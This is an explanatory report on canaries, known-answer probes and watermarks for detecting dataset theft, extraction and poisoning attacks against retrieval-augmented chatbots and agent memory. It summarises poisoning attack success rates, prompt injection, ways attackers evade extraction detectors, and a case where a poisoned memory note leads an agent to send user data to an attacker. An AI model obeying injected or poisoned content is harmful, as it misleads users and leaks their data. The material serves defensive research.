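Checksums can still cover part of this route. Splitting follows fixed rules, so the company could run the same splitter and compare the results, if the firm lets it read the stored passages. The company could also ask for a manifest at each stage. But two correct summaries of the same page can use different words, so a summary has no single correct checksum. Exact sentinels would fail here for the same reason. Juels and Kaliski designed theirs for files that don't change.

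A planted fact can survive rewording. The company might add a line saying that the bicycle store at its Lyon office closes at 18:40, then ask the system every week when the store closes. This is a known-answer probe, a question that the company asks at intervals and whose answer it planted or fixed beforehand. It tests the whole route from the original page to the answer, including stages the company can't inspect.

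The sampling formula also suits this use better than it suits poisoning, because damage from a faulty summariser or a botched index migration isn't targeted to avoid detection. If such a fault garbles or loses 1 percent of passages at random, 300 planted facts have a 95 percent chance of revealing it. Real faults may be less random, for example affecting only tables or exceptions to a rule. Detection then depends on the canaries' coverage, the share of possible corruptions that would disturb at least one of them. Three hundred simple sentences about opening hours would have poor coverage of faults in tables.

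The 95 percent figure also assumes that planted facts go missing only when there is a fault. But a summariser may drop a minor detail, or other passages may displace a canary in the search results. Suppose 2 percent of probes fail each week even when everything works. Then 300 probes produce about six failures in a normal week and about nine when a fault garbles another 1 percent of passages. An alarm set at 11 failures would go off in about 4 percent of normal weeks, but would have less than a one-in-three chance of catching the fault in any given week. The company would need roughly 3,000 probes to restore a 95 percent chance of catching the fault with a similar rate of false alarms.

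Juels and Kaliski concede that an archive able to tell checks from real requests could pass every check and still refuse to return the file. An untrustworthy search provider that recognised the weekly test questions could likewise answer them from an intact copy. The test questions should therefore look like employees' questions and arrive at irregular times.

None of these checks can establish whether a document was true when it entered the collection. If a supplier uses the normal upload form to submit a page with false payment details, the system adds it to the manifest and signs it like any other. The same happens when a user persuades an agent to remember something false, because the agent writes and signs the entry. A signature on Germain's hot-dog ranking would also have been valid, since he did write it. The record does show who submitted each document, which helps with tracing and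 removing a false one once someone has recognised it.

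## Planted markers and false facts that show a source was used

An influence canary is content planted in a document to help show whether a chatbot's answers depend on that document. The owner asks the chatbot questions that should bring up the planted content and looks for it in the answers. Checking that the document is intact doesn't show this, because a company's own chatbot may not use an intact page, while a rival's chatbot may use a stolen copy of it.

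Publishers of reference works used this method long before AI. The editors of the *New Oxford American Dictionary* included a word they had made up, "esquivalience", which later appeared on Dictionary.com. A trap on a map gave less clear evidence of copying. In the 1930s the General Drafting Company put an invented hamlet called Agloe on its map of New York State, and Agloe later appeared on a map by its competitor Rand McNally. By the usual account, Rand McNally had a good defence because the place now existed. Someone had seen the name on the first map and opened the Agloe General Store at that spot.

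Google ran a similar test on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, and published the results in 2011. Its engineers chose about 100 nonsense search terms, such as "hiybbprqag", and made Google return an unrelated page for each. Twenty engineers then searched Google for the terms, using Microsoft's browser and toolbar, and clicked on the planted results. Within weeks, Bing was returning the same pages for seven to nine of the terms. Microsoft replied that it learned from clicks that customers had agreed to share.

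The matches were clearly no coincidence, but they showed only that Google's results had influenced Bing, not whether Bing had copied them directly or learned from users' clicks. More than 90 of the 100 canaries produced no match. If each had an 8 percent chance of producing one, a test with only ten canaries would have found no match 43 percent of the time.

### The chance of a coincidental match

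Two people are very unlikely to make up the word "esquivalience" independently, but most planted facts are less distinctive. Suppose a travel publisher invents a guesthouse in Lyon run by a Madame Martin. A chatbot that has never seen the entry might still guess Martin, because it is the most common surname in France.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, explain how to put a limit on such coincidences. Their paper is about proving that a developer trained a model on someone's data, but the same reasoning works for a RAG system. The publisher would proceed as follows.

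1. It lists 200 plausible surnames for the owner of the guesthouse.
2. A computer draws one of them at random, say Perrin.
3. The publisher prints the entry with Perrin and keeps the other 199 names private as controls.
4. It asks the chatbot who runs the guesthouse.

If the chatbot has had no access to the entry, directly or indirectly, the draw can't have affected its answer. Whatever name it gives, the chance that the computer drew that name is at most 1 in 200. This holds even if the chatbot says Martin every time, because the randomness comes from the publisher's draw. The publisher therefore doesn't need to know which names the chatbot tends to give.

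The general rule allows for several guesses. If the publisher drew one of N versions and counts a match with any of k different answers, the chance of a coincidence is at most

k/N.

For any fixed set of k answers, at most k of the N versions can match, and each version had a 1/N chance of being drawn, so the chance of a coincidental match is at most k/N. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a news site that adds a random nine-digit number to each article. A tester who can see the probability a model assigns to each number could rank all one billion of them. The chance of the real number ranking in the top 1,000 by coincidence would be one in a million.

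Planting more facts strengthens the evidence quickly. With five invented guesthouses and a separate draw for each, the chance of two or more coincidental matches is about 10 × (1/200)², or one in 4,000. Testing more chatbots weakens the evidence. A publisher that planted one guesthouse and tested 50 chatbots that had not used the source would have up to a 25 percent chance of finding at least one coincidental match.

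The draw has to happen before publication. Zhang and colleagues show that it is unsound to plant a fact, find signs that a model was trained on it, and only then write similar facts for comparison. Text written later differs from the original in dates and topics, so a model may assign it a lower probability even if the model was never trained on the original. Unpublished drafts from the same period don't solve the problem, because publishing one version can change what other people write.

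That last difficulty also limits what a random draw can prove. If a travel blogger copies the Perrin entry and the chatbot gets it from the blog, the match is genuine, but the chatbot's operator never touched the publisher's database. The calculation also can't be used to interpret a miss, because a chatbot that holds the whole database may retrieve another entry or decline to answer.

### Watermarked documents in a dataset

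*Dataset Protection via Watermarked Canaries in Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to find out whether a RAG system is using a dataset without permission. Before releasing the dataset, the owner adds a few synthetic documents, called canaries, and leaves the real ones unchanged. Software makes each canary in five steps.

1. A language model takes a real document and notes its topic, subtopic, style and length.
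2. It invents entities that would fit the subtopic.
3. It writes descriptions of them and of how they interact.
4. Another model turns the descriptions into an article that carries a watermark, a statistical pattern in the choice of words.
5. A model writes a question that only someone who has read the article could answer.

To make the watermark, the software randomly divides the model's vocabulary of tokens (words and parts of words) into green and red halves. While the model writes, the software slightly raises the score of every green token, so the article contains more of them than expected by chance. A RAG system that retrieves the article tends to reuse its words, so some of the excess carries over into the answer.

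The owner asks the prepared questions, joins the answers together and counts the green tokens. If G of the T tokens are green and a share γ of the vocabulary is green, the test statistic is

z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T).

Suppose the answers contain 400 tokens. With half the vocabulary green, about 200 of them should be green by chance, with a standard deviation of 10. If 240 are green, z is 4, which would happen by chance about once in 30,000 tests. This calculation overstates the evidence because it treats every token as independent. If "hotel" is green, an answer about hotels will use it repeatedly, even if the system never used the dataset. An owner should therefore also run the test on systems that certainly don't hold the dataset.

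Liu and colleagues hid canaries in a collection of medical texts and combined it with about eight million web documents. The retriever found the right canary for all 500 of their questions. The table compares how often they detected the dataset, at a 1 percent false positive rate, with the results of an earlier method that watermarks every real document by paraphrasing it.

| Questions asked | Watermarked canaries | Paraphrasing every document |
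|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 34% |
| 8 | 99% | 52% |
| 12 | 100% | 79% |

Detection took 14 questions instead of 12 when the system's instructions included a rule against copying text word for word. Asking 14 different questions about a single canary revealed that the dataset had been used 97 percent of the time.

An alarm is good evidence that the system has at least one canary. It doesn't prove that the system holds the rest of the dataset or that its operator took anything directly from the owner. It also doesn't show that the dataset affects ordinary answers, since the test questions concern entities that no customer has heard of. A 1 percent false positive rate is also high for an accusation of theft. An owner who tested 100 innocent systems would accuse one on average, so raising the threshold and asking more questions would be wise.

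Liu and colleagues warn that people could misuse the method to make false claims of ownership. For example, someone could post a watermarked document where web crawlers will find it, then accuse whoever indexes it of stealing a private dataset.

### Meaningless strings in retrieved passages

*Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* describes CanaryRAG, a method for stopping users who try to copy a whole collection by getting the chatbot to repeat one passage after another. CanaryRAG adds random strings to the start of sentences in the retrieved passages. It checks each piece of the answer before releasing it, and stops the answer if a string appears.

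An attacker who knows about the strings can tell the model to leave them out or to encode its answer. CanaryRAG therefore runs the user's message a second time, in parallel, with an added instruction to copy out a passage in full. The output of this hidden run should contain the strings. If too many are missing, something in the user's message has probably suppressed or disguised them, and the software blocks the reply.

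The test used a medical chatbot. Both kinds of attacker who adapted to the defence also left their real request until the end of the message, to avoid disturbing the hidden run.

| Attack | Detected by checking the answer only | Detected with the hidden run |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request to copy the passages | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Tells the model to leave out the strings | 51.8% | 94.1% |
| Tells the model to disguise its output | 23.4% | 95.6% |

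In a separate test, an automated attack with up to 1,500 attempts recovered 97 percent of the chatbot's passages when the chatbot had no defence and 1.6 percent when it used CanaryRAG. A passage counted as recovered only if the output closely matched both its wording and its meaning, so a good summary didn't count. The defence hardly changed the quality or speed of normal answers, but it needed 1.9 times as much computation.

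Between 0.08 and 0.15 percent of harmless questions set off an alarm. A company that handles 2,000 questions a day would block two or three legitimate answers daily. The researchers suggest cutting off a user only after several alarms. At the higher rate, someone who asks 100 harmless questions has a 14 percent chance of at least one alarm but about a one in 2,000 chance of three. These figures assume that false alarms are independent, but an employee whose job involves quoting rules exactly may trigger them repeatedly.

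An alarm from the visible answer proves that the model was reproducing marked text. An alarm from the hidden run shows only that the message interfered with copying. Neither alarm proves bad intent. Passages can also influence an answer without triggering an alarm. For example, an employee who asks for the hotel limit gets "140 euros" from a passage, and no string appears. CanaryRAG is designed not to flag this kind of use, since the chatbot is meant to answer questions from the passages. It also can't tell a genuine passage from a poisoned one, because both get strings after retrieval.

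### Random strings, rare words and false facts compared

In *ContextLeak*, Choi, Cao and colleagues (2025) directly compared different kinds of canary. They wanted to know whether privacy protections stopped task examples in a model's prompt, such as patient records with the correct diagnosis, from affecting what users see.

In each run, a virtual coin toss decided whether one of the examples would be a canary. An auditor who didn't know the result looked at the output and guessed whether the canary was there. Accuracy of 50 percent meant that the output gave nothing away, and 100 percent meant that it always revealed the canary. The canaries were of three kinds:

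- 64 random hexadecimal digits (0 to 9 and a to f)
- 16 rare word fragments strung together
- a false statement, such as that the sun rises in the west

Random digits gave the most consistent results across three large models, especially when the auditor presented the string as a new task and asked the model to complete it. Each combination of canary, question and model was run only about 100 times, so small differences between them are unreliable.

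In theory, random digits should also cause fewer false positives. Choi and colleagues expect false positives when a canary appeared in the model's training data, because the model may recognise it even when it isn't in the prompt. Plenty of ordinary text mentions the sun rising in the west, but there are 2²⁵⁶ possible strings of 64 hexadecimal digits, so a new one will almost certainly not be in the training data.

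One of the protections used GPT-5 to check each output for leaked examples. It stopped a crude attack that asked the model to print every example, but not the canary test. The auditor had asked for one label if the canary was present and another if it wasn't, so a single digit revealed whether it was there. An influence canary can therefore work without appearing in the output, as long as it changes the output in a way the tester can predict.

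Because a coin toss decides whether the canary is in the prompt, a consistent difference between the two groups of runs must come from the canary. This is stronger evidence of influence than either of the other methods gives. But the test requires someone who can add items to the prompt and remove them, so it won't work on a rival's chatbot. It also doesn't show that a stranger could extract a patient's record, since in the most effective tests the auditor already knew the string and asked about it by name.

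For the same reason, the ranking of canaries may not apply to normal use. A model that can find 64 random digits on request will probably leave them out of a summary, but it might include a false fact. The method also worked poorly with small models. Accuracy with two of them stayed between 50 and 62 percent at every level of protection, apparently because they followed the instructions badly. A failed test may therefore reflect a weak model rather than good privacy.

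### A fictitious eye disease

The best-known test with a false fact took place on the open web. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026) records that researchers at Gothenburg University in Sweden invented an eye disease called bixonimania and published fake papers about it. The papers contained plenty of warning signs, including invented authors and affiliations and a funder named the University of Fellowship of the Ring, according to Gavi's *The fake disease that fooled the internet*.

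Chatbots began describing the disease as real within weeks. According to The Star's *Bixonimania* (2026), which draws on reporting in *Nature*, Microsoft Copilot called it a rare disease on 13 April 2024, and two weeks later Perplexity gave its prevalence as one in 90,000. Google's Gemini linked it to blue light and recommended seeing an eye doctor, and ChatGPT gave it as a diagnosis to people who asked about eyelid problems.

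These replies vary in how strongly they show that the fake papers influenced a chatbot. If a user asks what bixonimania is, a chatbot may treat the name as real without having seen the papers. A diagnosis of bixonimania for someone who mentions only sore eyelids is much stronger evidence, because the chatbot must have got the word from somewhere other than the user. The prevalence figure is hard to interpret, since a chatbot that accepts the disease as real could also make up a number for it. Printing a randomly chosen prevalence in the fake papers would have settled this.

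The speed suggests that at least some of the chatbots found the papers through web search, because developers usually take months to train and release a new model. But a canary on a public page can't prove how it reached a chatbot. The name soon appeared on other pages, and a chatbot could have picked it up from any of them.

The invention also reached the medical literature. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 patients with dark skin around the eyes, appeared in the journal *Cureus* in November 2024. The editor-in-chief retracted it 16 months later. The journal's *Retraction* notice (2026) attributes the decision to three irrelevant references, including one to "a fictitious disease", and states that the authors disagree with it.

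### When the canary is itself a falsehood

The bixonimania test worked as a canary by misinforming people, some of whom may have been worried about their eyes. A company that plants false facts in its own collection takes a similar risk on a smaller scale, because its chatbot may repeat them to users. Defenders should therefore be reluctant to plant false facts in a source they want to protect, though the alternatives all have drawbacks.

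*Meaningless strings* don't mislead anyone, but they mostly reveal copying rather than use. They are also easy to remove. When Liu and colleagues put random characters into the medical documents, a simple filter for unnatural text flagged 10 percent of the 50-word blocks, but none from their watermarked articles. CanaryRAG avoids this weakness by adding its strings after retrieval, but only the system's operator can do that.

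Inventing an entity is safer than changing a fact about a real one. A false closing time for a real pharmacy could hurt someone, whereas few people will ask about a guesthouse that doesn't exist. Liu and colleagues found that their canaries had no effect on the accuracy of answers about real documents, but they didn't measure the effect on people whose questions resemble a canary, such as a tourist looking for a guesthouse in Lyon. But the less a canary has to do with real questions, the less you can learn from it about whether the source influences the answers people rely on. Invented entities may also fail a fact-check, which would help an attacker recognise them.

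The company could instead filter the chatbot's answers and remove any canary before a user sees it. This is sensible, but a filter that looks for "18:40" will miss "twenty to seven". If the chatbot repeats a canary once a day and the filter misses one in 20, a false fact reaches a user about every three weeks. The filter also can't restore a real passage that the canary displaced, or protect users of someone else's chatbot, where a stolen dataset would end up.

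A canary can often be true. The matching test requires a random choice, and a company can choose among true statements. For example, its travel rules could illustrate an expense claim with the number of a real receipt, picked at random from 200. A chatbot that gives the right number has almost certainly used the page or a copy of it. The drawback, again, is that a summariser might leave the number out.

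Random wording is another option. *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* (2026) describes STAMP, a method in which the owner publishes one version of a text, keeps other rephrasings private and checks whether a model assigns the published wording a higher probability. The facts stay the same, but the tester needs to see the model's probabilities, which many commercial chatbots don't reveal. Rewording can also reduce accuracy, as in Liu and colleagues' experiments, where paraphrasing a collection of Chinese poems to add a watermark cut the share of correct answers about them from 91 to 72 percent.

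If none of these alternatives works and the company has to plant a false fact, it should choose one that would do little damage if someone believed it, and record where it is. It should also keep the false fact off public pages, because deleting the original won't remove copies that other people have made.

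## Canaries against poisoned documents in retrieval systems

Checking old pages can't reveal a newly added false one, but asking the system questions with known answers might, because a poisoned page does harm only when the retriever returns it for a question. The main difficulty is choosing which questions to ask.

### What has to be detected

Research on this kind of poisoning largely began with PoisonedRAG, an attack in which Zou and colleagues added five false passages per targeted question. *TRIS* (2026), a paper on a later defence, calls it the first systematic demonstration against language models that use retrieval. Xu and colleagues give its success rate as 97 percent on Natural Questions, a standard set of real search queries.

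A later test found lower rates. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, ran 13 attacks against seven defences under the same conditions. With GPT-4o-mini as the language model, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 62 to 64 percent of the questions they tried from the Natural Questions dataset. Most of these questions retrieved only one correct passage, so the false ones had little competition. When the researchers added many more correct passages to the collection, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell to between 3 and 5 percent. The most persistent attack, a version of CorruptRAG, still succeeded on 20 percent of questions in the enriched collection and 44 percent in another enriched dataset.

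A company's travel rules are probably more like the original collection than the enriched one. The hotel limit may appear on only one page, and a supplier's bank details almost certainly appear on only one. Repeating important facts on several pages would make poisoning harder, but someone would have to keep all the copies up to date.

Attackers can also succeed with less text. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a single document per question, which presented the false answer as a recent correction of the true one. The attack succeeded 61 to 91 percent of the time across three datasets and four small language models, but the document collections were very small. For Natural Questions, the researchers indexed at most 127 of the 2.7 million genuine passages, so the false document was almost certain to rank highly.

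Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, dropped the assumption that the attacker knows what users will ask. Their software generates likely questions and writes one document to suit them. When the aim was to change a single fact, the document reached the top five results for 76 to 100 percent of the real questions. Once there, it changed the answer 75 to 96 percent of the time. Multiplying the two rates for each dataset gives an overall success rate of 59 to 96 percent.

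When one document had to falsify many facts at once, the overall success rate fell to 16–19 percent. An attacker with a single document therefore has to choose between reliably changing one answer and targeting many answers with a low chance of changing each.

### Questions with a known answer

The simplest canary for a retrieval system is a passage that should rank first for one question. Suppose the company plants a rule saying that visitors to its depot in Besançon, which does not exist, may spend 117 euros a night on a hotel. Every night, software queries the retriever for the Besançon limit and checks the five passages it returns. The canary ranks first with a score of 0.86, followed by four real passages on the general hotel limit (0.74), expensive cities (0.70), early booking (0.67) and train travel (0.63).

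An attacker now adds a page saying that the general limit is 410 euros. The result of the nightly check depends on how well that page scores for the Besançon question.

| Score of the poisoned page | Effect on the five results |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | None |
| 0.69 | It enters in fourth place and pushes out the passage on train travel; the canary stays first |
| 0.90 | It takes first place and the canary drops to second |

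The poisoned page can move the canary down only by scoring higher than it for the canary's own question. The attacker wrote the page for a different question, so this would happen only by accident. Even then, the canary would still be among the five results. Pushing it out would take five pages scoring above the canary's 0.86.

A canary in fifth place would be more sensitive, because a single page scoring above 0.63 would push it out, whether that page was poisoned or a genuine new page on hotels. A canary that ranks first by a wide margin rarely gives false alarms but also rarely detects poison. Moving it closer to the cut-off increases both detections and false alarms.

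It's usually better to probe with the question the attacker is targeting. The company can check every night that a search for the hotel limit still returns the real hotel rule first. This probe needs no invented depot and can't mislead an employee. The attacker has to make his page rank well for this question, which changes the results the probe examines.

The company won't know the attacker's exact wording, however. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026) gives an idea of how much this matters. In five artificial collections, the researchers added poison written for one set of questions and then tried others. The poison reached the top five results for:

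- 75 to 100 percent of the questions it was written for
- 12 to 38 percent of other questions on the same topic
- none of 40 questions on unrelated topics

So a single probe on the right topic would probably have missed the poison. But each collection had eight test questions of the second kind, and the poison always appeared in the results for at least one of them. Eight differently worded probes on the right topic would therefore have caught all five attacks, if the company checked every passage in the results and not just the first. Five artificial collections are too few to show that eight is the right number, but several probes per topic are clearly better than one.

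Software can check the search results, the final answer or both. Checking the results takes less computation because it doesn't involve the language model, and it can find a poisoned page that hasn't yet changed an answer. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) measures this stage separately because a document can displace genuine evidence before the model has acted on anything in it. Checking the answer tests the whole system, but answers vary in wording from one night to the next, which makes false alarms more likely.

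Unlike decoy documents, the probe questions aren't in the collection, so an attacker who reads every page can't tell which ones the company asks. He could learn them from the query logs, though, if they stand out from employees' questions.

### Watching what appears beside a canary

In the example, the poisoned page that scored 0.69 left the canary in first place. The company could still have caught the poisoned page by noticing a new page in fourth place.

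This kind of monitoring needs a stored list of the five documents that each probe normally returns. Software compares the new results with the list and looks up any new document in the company's record of who added what. If the travel department added the document, someone approves it and updates the list, but if it came through a supplier's upload form, someone reads it.

The workload depends on how often genuine pages change the results. If the company publishes 50 pages a week and one in ten enters the results of a probe, staff have five new pages a week to check, which seems reasonable. A news archive that adds thousands of pages a day would need a different approach.

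A person should approve each change to the stored lists. If the company's software automatically accepted each night's results as the new baseline, a poisoned page would raise one alarm and then become part of the list. *Coverage Is Not Redundancy* (2026) discusses a similar choice in systems that screen new documents. Comparing a new document with a frozen reference collection ignores later deletions, while comparing it with the live collection lets earlier decisions affect later ones.

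A company can also study the results of its employees' real questions. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) compares how often the retriever returns a document for sensitive questions and for harmless ones:

QPD = sensitive retrievals / (sensitive retrievals + harmless retrievals).

For example, a false page that comes up 30 times for questions about payments and never for anything else scores 1. A general travel policy that comes up for 20 sensitive questions and 60 harmless ones scores 0.25. Of the signals the researchers tested, this one was the most consistent across collections.

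The genuine page with a supplier's bank details would also score close to 1, so a high score is a reason to check where a page came from, not to delete it. The method also works only after people have asked the sensitive questions, and by then some of them may have received the false answer. Probes can find the page before anyone asks. Xu and colleagues recommend that defences rely more on where documents come from and how they behave across many questions, because recent poison is fluent and no longer looks odd.

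### Where to put 200 probes

Suppose a collection covers 10,000 topics and the company has one probe on each of 200 of them. If an attacker picks a topic at random, the chance that it has a probe, called the probes' coverage, is 200/10,000, or 2 percent. Asking the same 200 questions every hour instead of every night would find poison on those topics sooner, but it wouldn't raise the coverage.

The chance of catching the attack is even lower, because a probe on the right topic may not retrieve the poisoned page. If each such probe has a 25 percent chance of retrieving it, a figure in the middle of the range measured for questions on the same topic, the overall chance of catching the attack is 0.5 percent.

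Attackers don't pick topics at random, though, and the company can use that. Suppose 100 of the topics concern payments, spending limits or safety, and 60 percent of attacks target one of these. The table assumes that probes on the same topic work independently.

| Placement of the probes | Attacked topic has a probe | A probe finds the poison |
|---|---|---|
| 200 random topics, one probe each | 2% | 0.5% |
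| 100 risky topics and 100 others, one probe each | 60% | 15% |
| 100 risky topics, two probes each | 60% | 26% |
| 100 risky topics, eight probes each (800 in all) | 60% | 54% |

Moving half of the probes to the risky topics raises the chance of success thirtyfold without adding any probes. If the company has guessed wrong and the attacks fall evenly on all topics, this second arrangement still covers 2 percent of them, so it loses nothing, while the third covers only 1 percent. An attacker who learns which topics have probes can avoid them, which is a good reason to keep a few probes in unexpected places.

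Going from 200 probes to 800 takes little extra work if software checks only the search results. A company could have a program write a question for each of the 10,000 topics, using the existing pages as the known answers. False alarms would then be the main limit. If one probe in 1,000 gives a false alarm each night, 10,000 probes produce ten a night, compared with one every five nights for 200.

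Attacks on many topics are much easier to notice. With 200 probes placed at random, the sampling formula used for damaged files gives a 2 percent chance that at least one attacked topic has a probe if the attacker targets one topic. The chance rises to 18 percent for ten topics, 64 percent for 50 and 95 percent for 150. An indexing fault can affect almost everything, in which case a handful of checks is enough to detect it. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) checked seven passages spread across each of its three collections, including the first and the last, to confirm that every stored vector still matched its text. A shift of one place while joining parts of an index would have mismatched long runs of passages, and the system would have kept returning fluent, wrong results without reporting an error.

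*Coverage Is Not Containment* (2026), the closest published test of coverage, examines a gate that screens documents before they enter a collection. The gate counts how many of a set of reference questions, called sentinels, would return the new document, and rejects it if the count is too high. This is a sensible way to stop a page written to come up for a wide range of questions, but a page aimed at one question may come up for very few sentinels.

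The researchers tried the attack on 10,200 questions. A single document got past the gate and poisoned the results for 50.6 percent of them. The attack worked for 61 percent of questions far from the centre of the collection, where few sentinels were nearby, and for 38 percent of those near the centre. For the remaining questions, slightly changing the document was usually enough to make the attack work.

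This suggests where known-answer probes are likely to be missing. It isn't a miss rate for them, because the gate reacts only when a document comes up for many sentinels, whereas a company can investigate a new document that appears for just one. A company that took its probes from the most frequently asked questions would cover common topics well but leave out a supplier it pays once a year, even though that supplier may be the better target for a fraudster.

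### An instruction with a known reply

Some poisoned documents contain instructions for the language model, with or without false facts. This attack is called prompt injection, and it works because a model can't reliably distinguish text it should only read from instructions it should follow.

Known-answer detection uses this weakness to detect instructions hidden in outside text. Before the system uses a piece of text, software gives it to a language model, preceded by an instruction to repeat a random string and ignore everything that follows. If the text is harmless, the model should return the string. If the text contains its own instructions, the model may follow those instead and fail to return the string, which triggers an alarm. The expected reply serves as the canary, so nothing needs to be added to the collection.

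*Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) found this detector the most effective of those it compared, with few false alarms. The detector missed attacks whose instructions were too weak to override its own.

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, tried to fix this by training the detecting model to be easier to hijack. This makes the model more likely to follow an attacker's instructions, which reveals the attack. The model is used only for detection, so hijacking it does no harm. In their tests, the trained version had almost no false alarms and missed at most 7 percent of attacks. It did worse when the attacker wanted the system to perform its normal task but get the wrong result.

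Later tests were much less favourable. *AlignSentinel* (2026) tested the trained detector on eight subject areas. The table gives its results for attacks hidden in outside text, the case that matters for retrieval. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *LongPIBench*, then tested both versions on papers, CVs, code and emails thousands of words long. Several of these researchers had also developed the trained detector, so they had no obvious reason to make it look bad.

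| Detector and test | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original method, 2025 | up to 10% | up to 21% |
| Trained version, developers' test, 2025 | near 0% | up to 7% |
| Trained version, eight subject areas, 2026 | 0–48% | 0–31% |
| Original method, long documents, 2026 | 100% | 0% |
| Trained version, long documents, 2026 | 54–100% | 0–14% |

On long documents, the original method flagged every harmless text as well as every poisoned one, so its perfect detection rate doesn't show that it can tell them apart. The model apparently lost track of a short instruction once thousands of words followed it. Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM*, also found a structural weakness in the whole approach. An attacker who knows about the check can exploit this weakness to cut the detection rate to as little as 1.5 percent.

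A RAG system retrieves passages of about a paragraph, and the method should work better on those than on whole documents. But checking several passages per question makes a false alarm more likely. If 2 percent of harmless passages raise a false alarm and each question retrieves five passages, almost 10 percent of questions trigger at least one, or about 190 of every 2,000 questions a day. Checking each passage only once, when it enters the collection, avoids repeated alarms but still flags 20,000 harmless passages in a collection of a million.

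The more basic problem is that much poisoning involves no instructions. A page that gives the hotel limit as 410 euros contains no command, so the detecting model will probably return its string as it would for a true page, and the check will pass. Lu and colleagues point out that their attack places false statements in the collection, not commands. Known-answer detection may be useful as one filter among several, but a company can't rely on it to find false facts.

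### Detectors that read the documents

The main alternative to canaries is to examine the documents. The oldest detectors measure perplexity, which is how hard a text is for a language model to predict. These detectors work well against attacks that add strings of odd characters but badly against fluent prose. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, a perplexity filter lowered the success rate of the PoisonedRAG attack from 62 to 60 percent. Chen and colleagues found that their poisoned documents were about as predictable as genuine ones.

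They also asked GPT-4o mini to pick out the poisoned documents. It caught every document from two of the cruder attacks and 28 percent of those containing injected instructions, but only 2.6 percent of those from their own attack. It raised no false alarms. A newer model might do better, but a well-written page with the wrong hotel limit would still look just like one with the right limit. Detecting the error requires knowing the right limit, which a known-answer probe supplies.

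Comparing passages with each other is more promising. TrustRAG, the best defence in the benchmark, groups similar passages among the search results and changes how the language model uses them. It cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 62 to 5 percent, and no attack on Natural Questions succeeded more than 6 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues still consider its protection limited. Grouping may reveal less when the attacker adds only one document, and Lu and colleagues didn't test their single-document attack against TrustRAG.

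Other detectors use a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Many retrieval systems use a second model, called a reranker, to improve the order of the search results. In *Defending RAG Against Knowledge Poisoning Using Cross-Encoder Activation Signals*, Moradi, Noughabi and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on the reranker's activations for each passage. It detected more than 85 percent of poisoned result sets, with very few false alarms, and replaced the suspicious passages. This reduced the attack's success by 89 percent on average across three datasets.

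*Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports a similar result for documents written to plant false memories in AI agents. Detectors that read a model's activations reached an AUROC above 0.95 after training on only 125 documents, which means they scored a random poisoned document higher than a random clean one more than 95 percent of the time. AUROC doesn't measure how many false alarms a company would get, because that depends on where the company sets the threshold.

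These detection rates are far higher than the 15 or 26 percent calculated for 200 well-placed probes. A detector can also examine every document on every topic. But it learns from known attacks and may miss a new one, as GPT-4o mini missed the documents from *MIRAGE*. A probe doesn't depend on the attacker's writing style, because a poisoned page that comes up for the probe's question changes the results.

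Probes can also reveal attacks that leave no trace in the text. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) describes one in which the stored passage is harmless but its vector is false, so the retriever returns the passage for the wrong questions. An insider could use this to bring up an old hotel rule instead of the current one. A detector that reads the passage would find nothing wrong, but a probe on hotel limits would show the old rule ranked first.

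The two methods work well together because probes can reduce the number of documents a detector has to check. A detector with a 1 percent false positive rate would wrongly flag about 10,000 passages in a collection of a million. If it checked only the 20 passages that newly appeared in a night's probe results, it would produce a false alarm about once every five nights. Probes would miss poison on topics they don't cover, so the company might still want to run the detector on everything that comes from outside.

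### Nobody seems to have tested planted canaries

No published experiment appears to have planted canaries in a document collection and measured how many poisoning attacks they catch. The detection chances given above for probes were calculated, and their most important input, the 25 percent figure, comes from five artificial collections.

Xu and colleagues reviewed 56 papers on defending RAG systems, published up to April 2026, and none of the defences they describe uses canaries in this way. Only two of the 56 papers cover protection against attacks aimed at many questions or records at once, and both are about privacy. Other work plants text for different purposes. *SentinelRAG* (2026) adds invented entries to a collection so that its owner can prove someone copied it, and CanaryRAG, described in *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game*, stops users from extracting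 passages. The sentinels in the gate experiment are questions used to screen new documents, and the researchers planted nothing.

The experiment wouldn't be hard to do, because the attacks and the collections are public. Researchers could run a seeded trial, aiming some of the poisoned documents at one question and others at many. The collection would need to be large, because poisoned documents get into the results too easily when there are only a hundred other passages.

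Running half of the probes on invented facts and half on real ones would be useful. The Besançon depot example suggests that the real ones would catch more. If so, a company that wants to detect poisoning could work on a good list of questions instead of adding invented facts to its documents.

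## Canaries in the memory of AI agents

Planted items are harder to monitor in an agent's memory than in a document collection, because the agent keeps rewriting its memory and may read it without leaving a record. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) gives an example of an attack that benefits from both. An agent reads a web page and saves a note about it in its own words, so the note looks like its other notes. Weeks later, when the user asks about backups, the agent recalls the note and sends the user's data to an attacker.

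Inspecting the note when the agent saved it might not have helped, because a poisoned memory can look harmless until a later request leads the agent to use it. The note would also have had a valid signature.

The agent's software determines whether anyone could have seen it recall the note. Some agents look things up by calling a memory tool, and each call is logged. In other systems, the framework (the software that runs the model) selects relevant memories and adds them to the model's input. Unless someone has set up the framework to record this, the log contains the agent's actions but not the memories it used.

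*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that agents do better on long tasks when they save and retrieve memories freely, but that this also gives attackers more ways to attack them.

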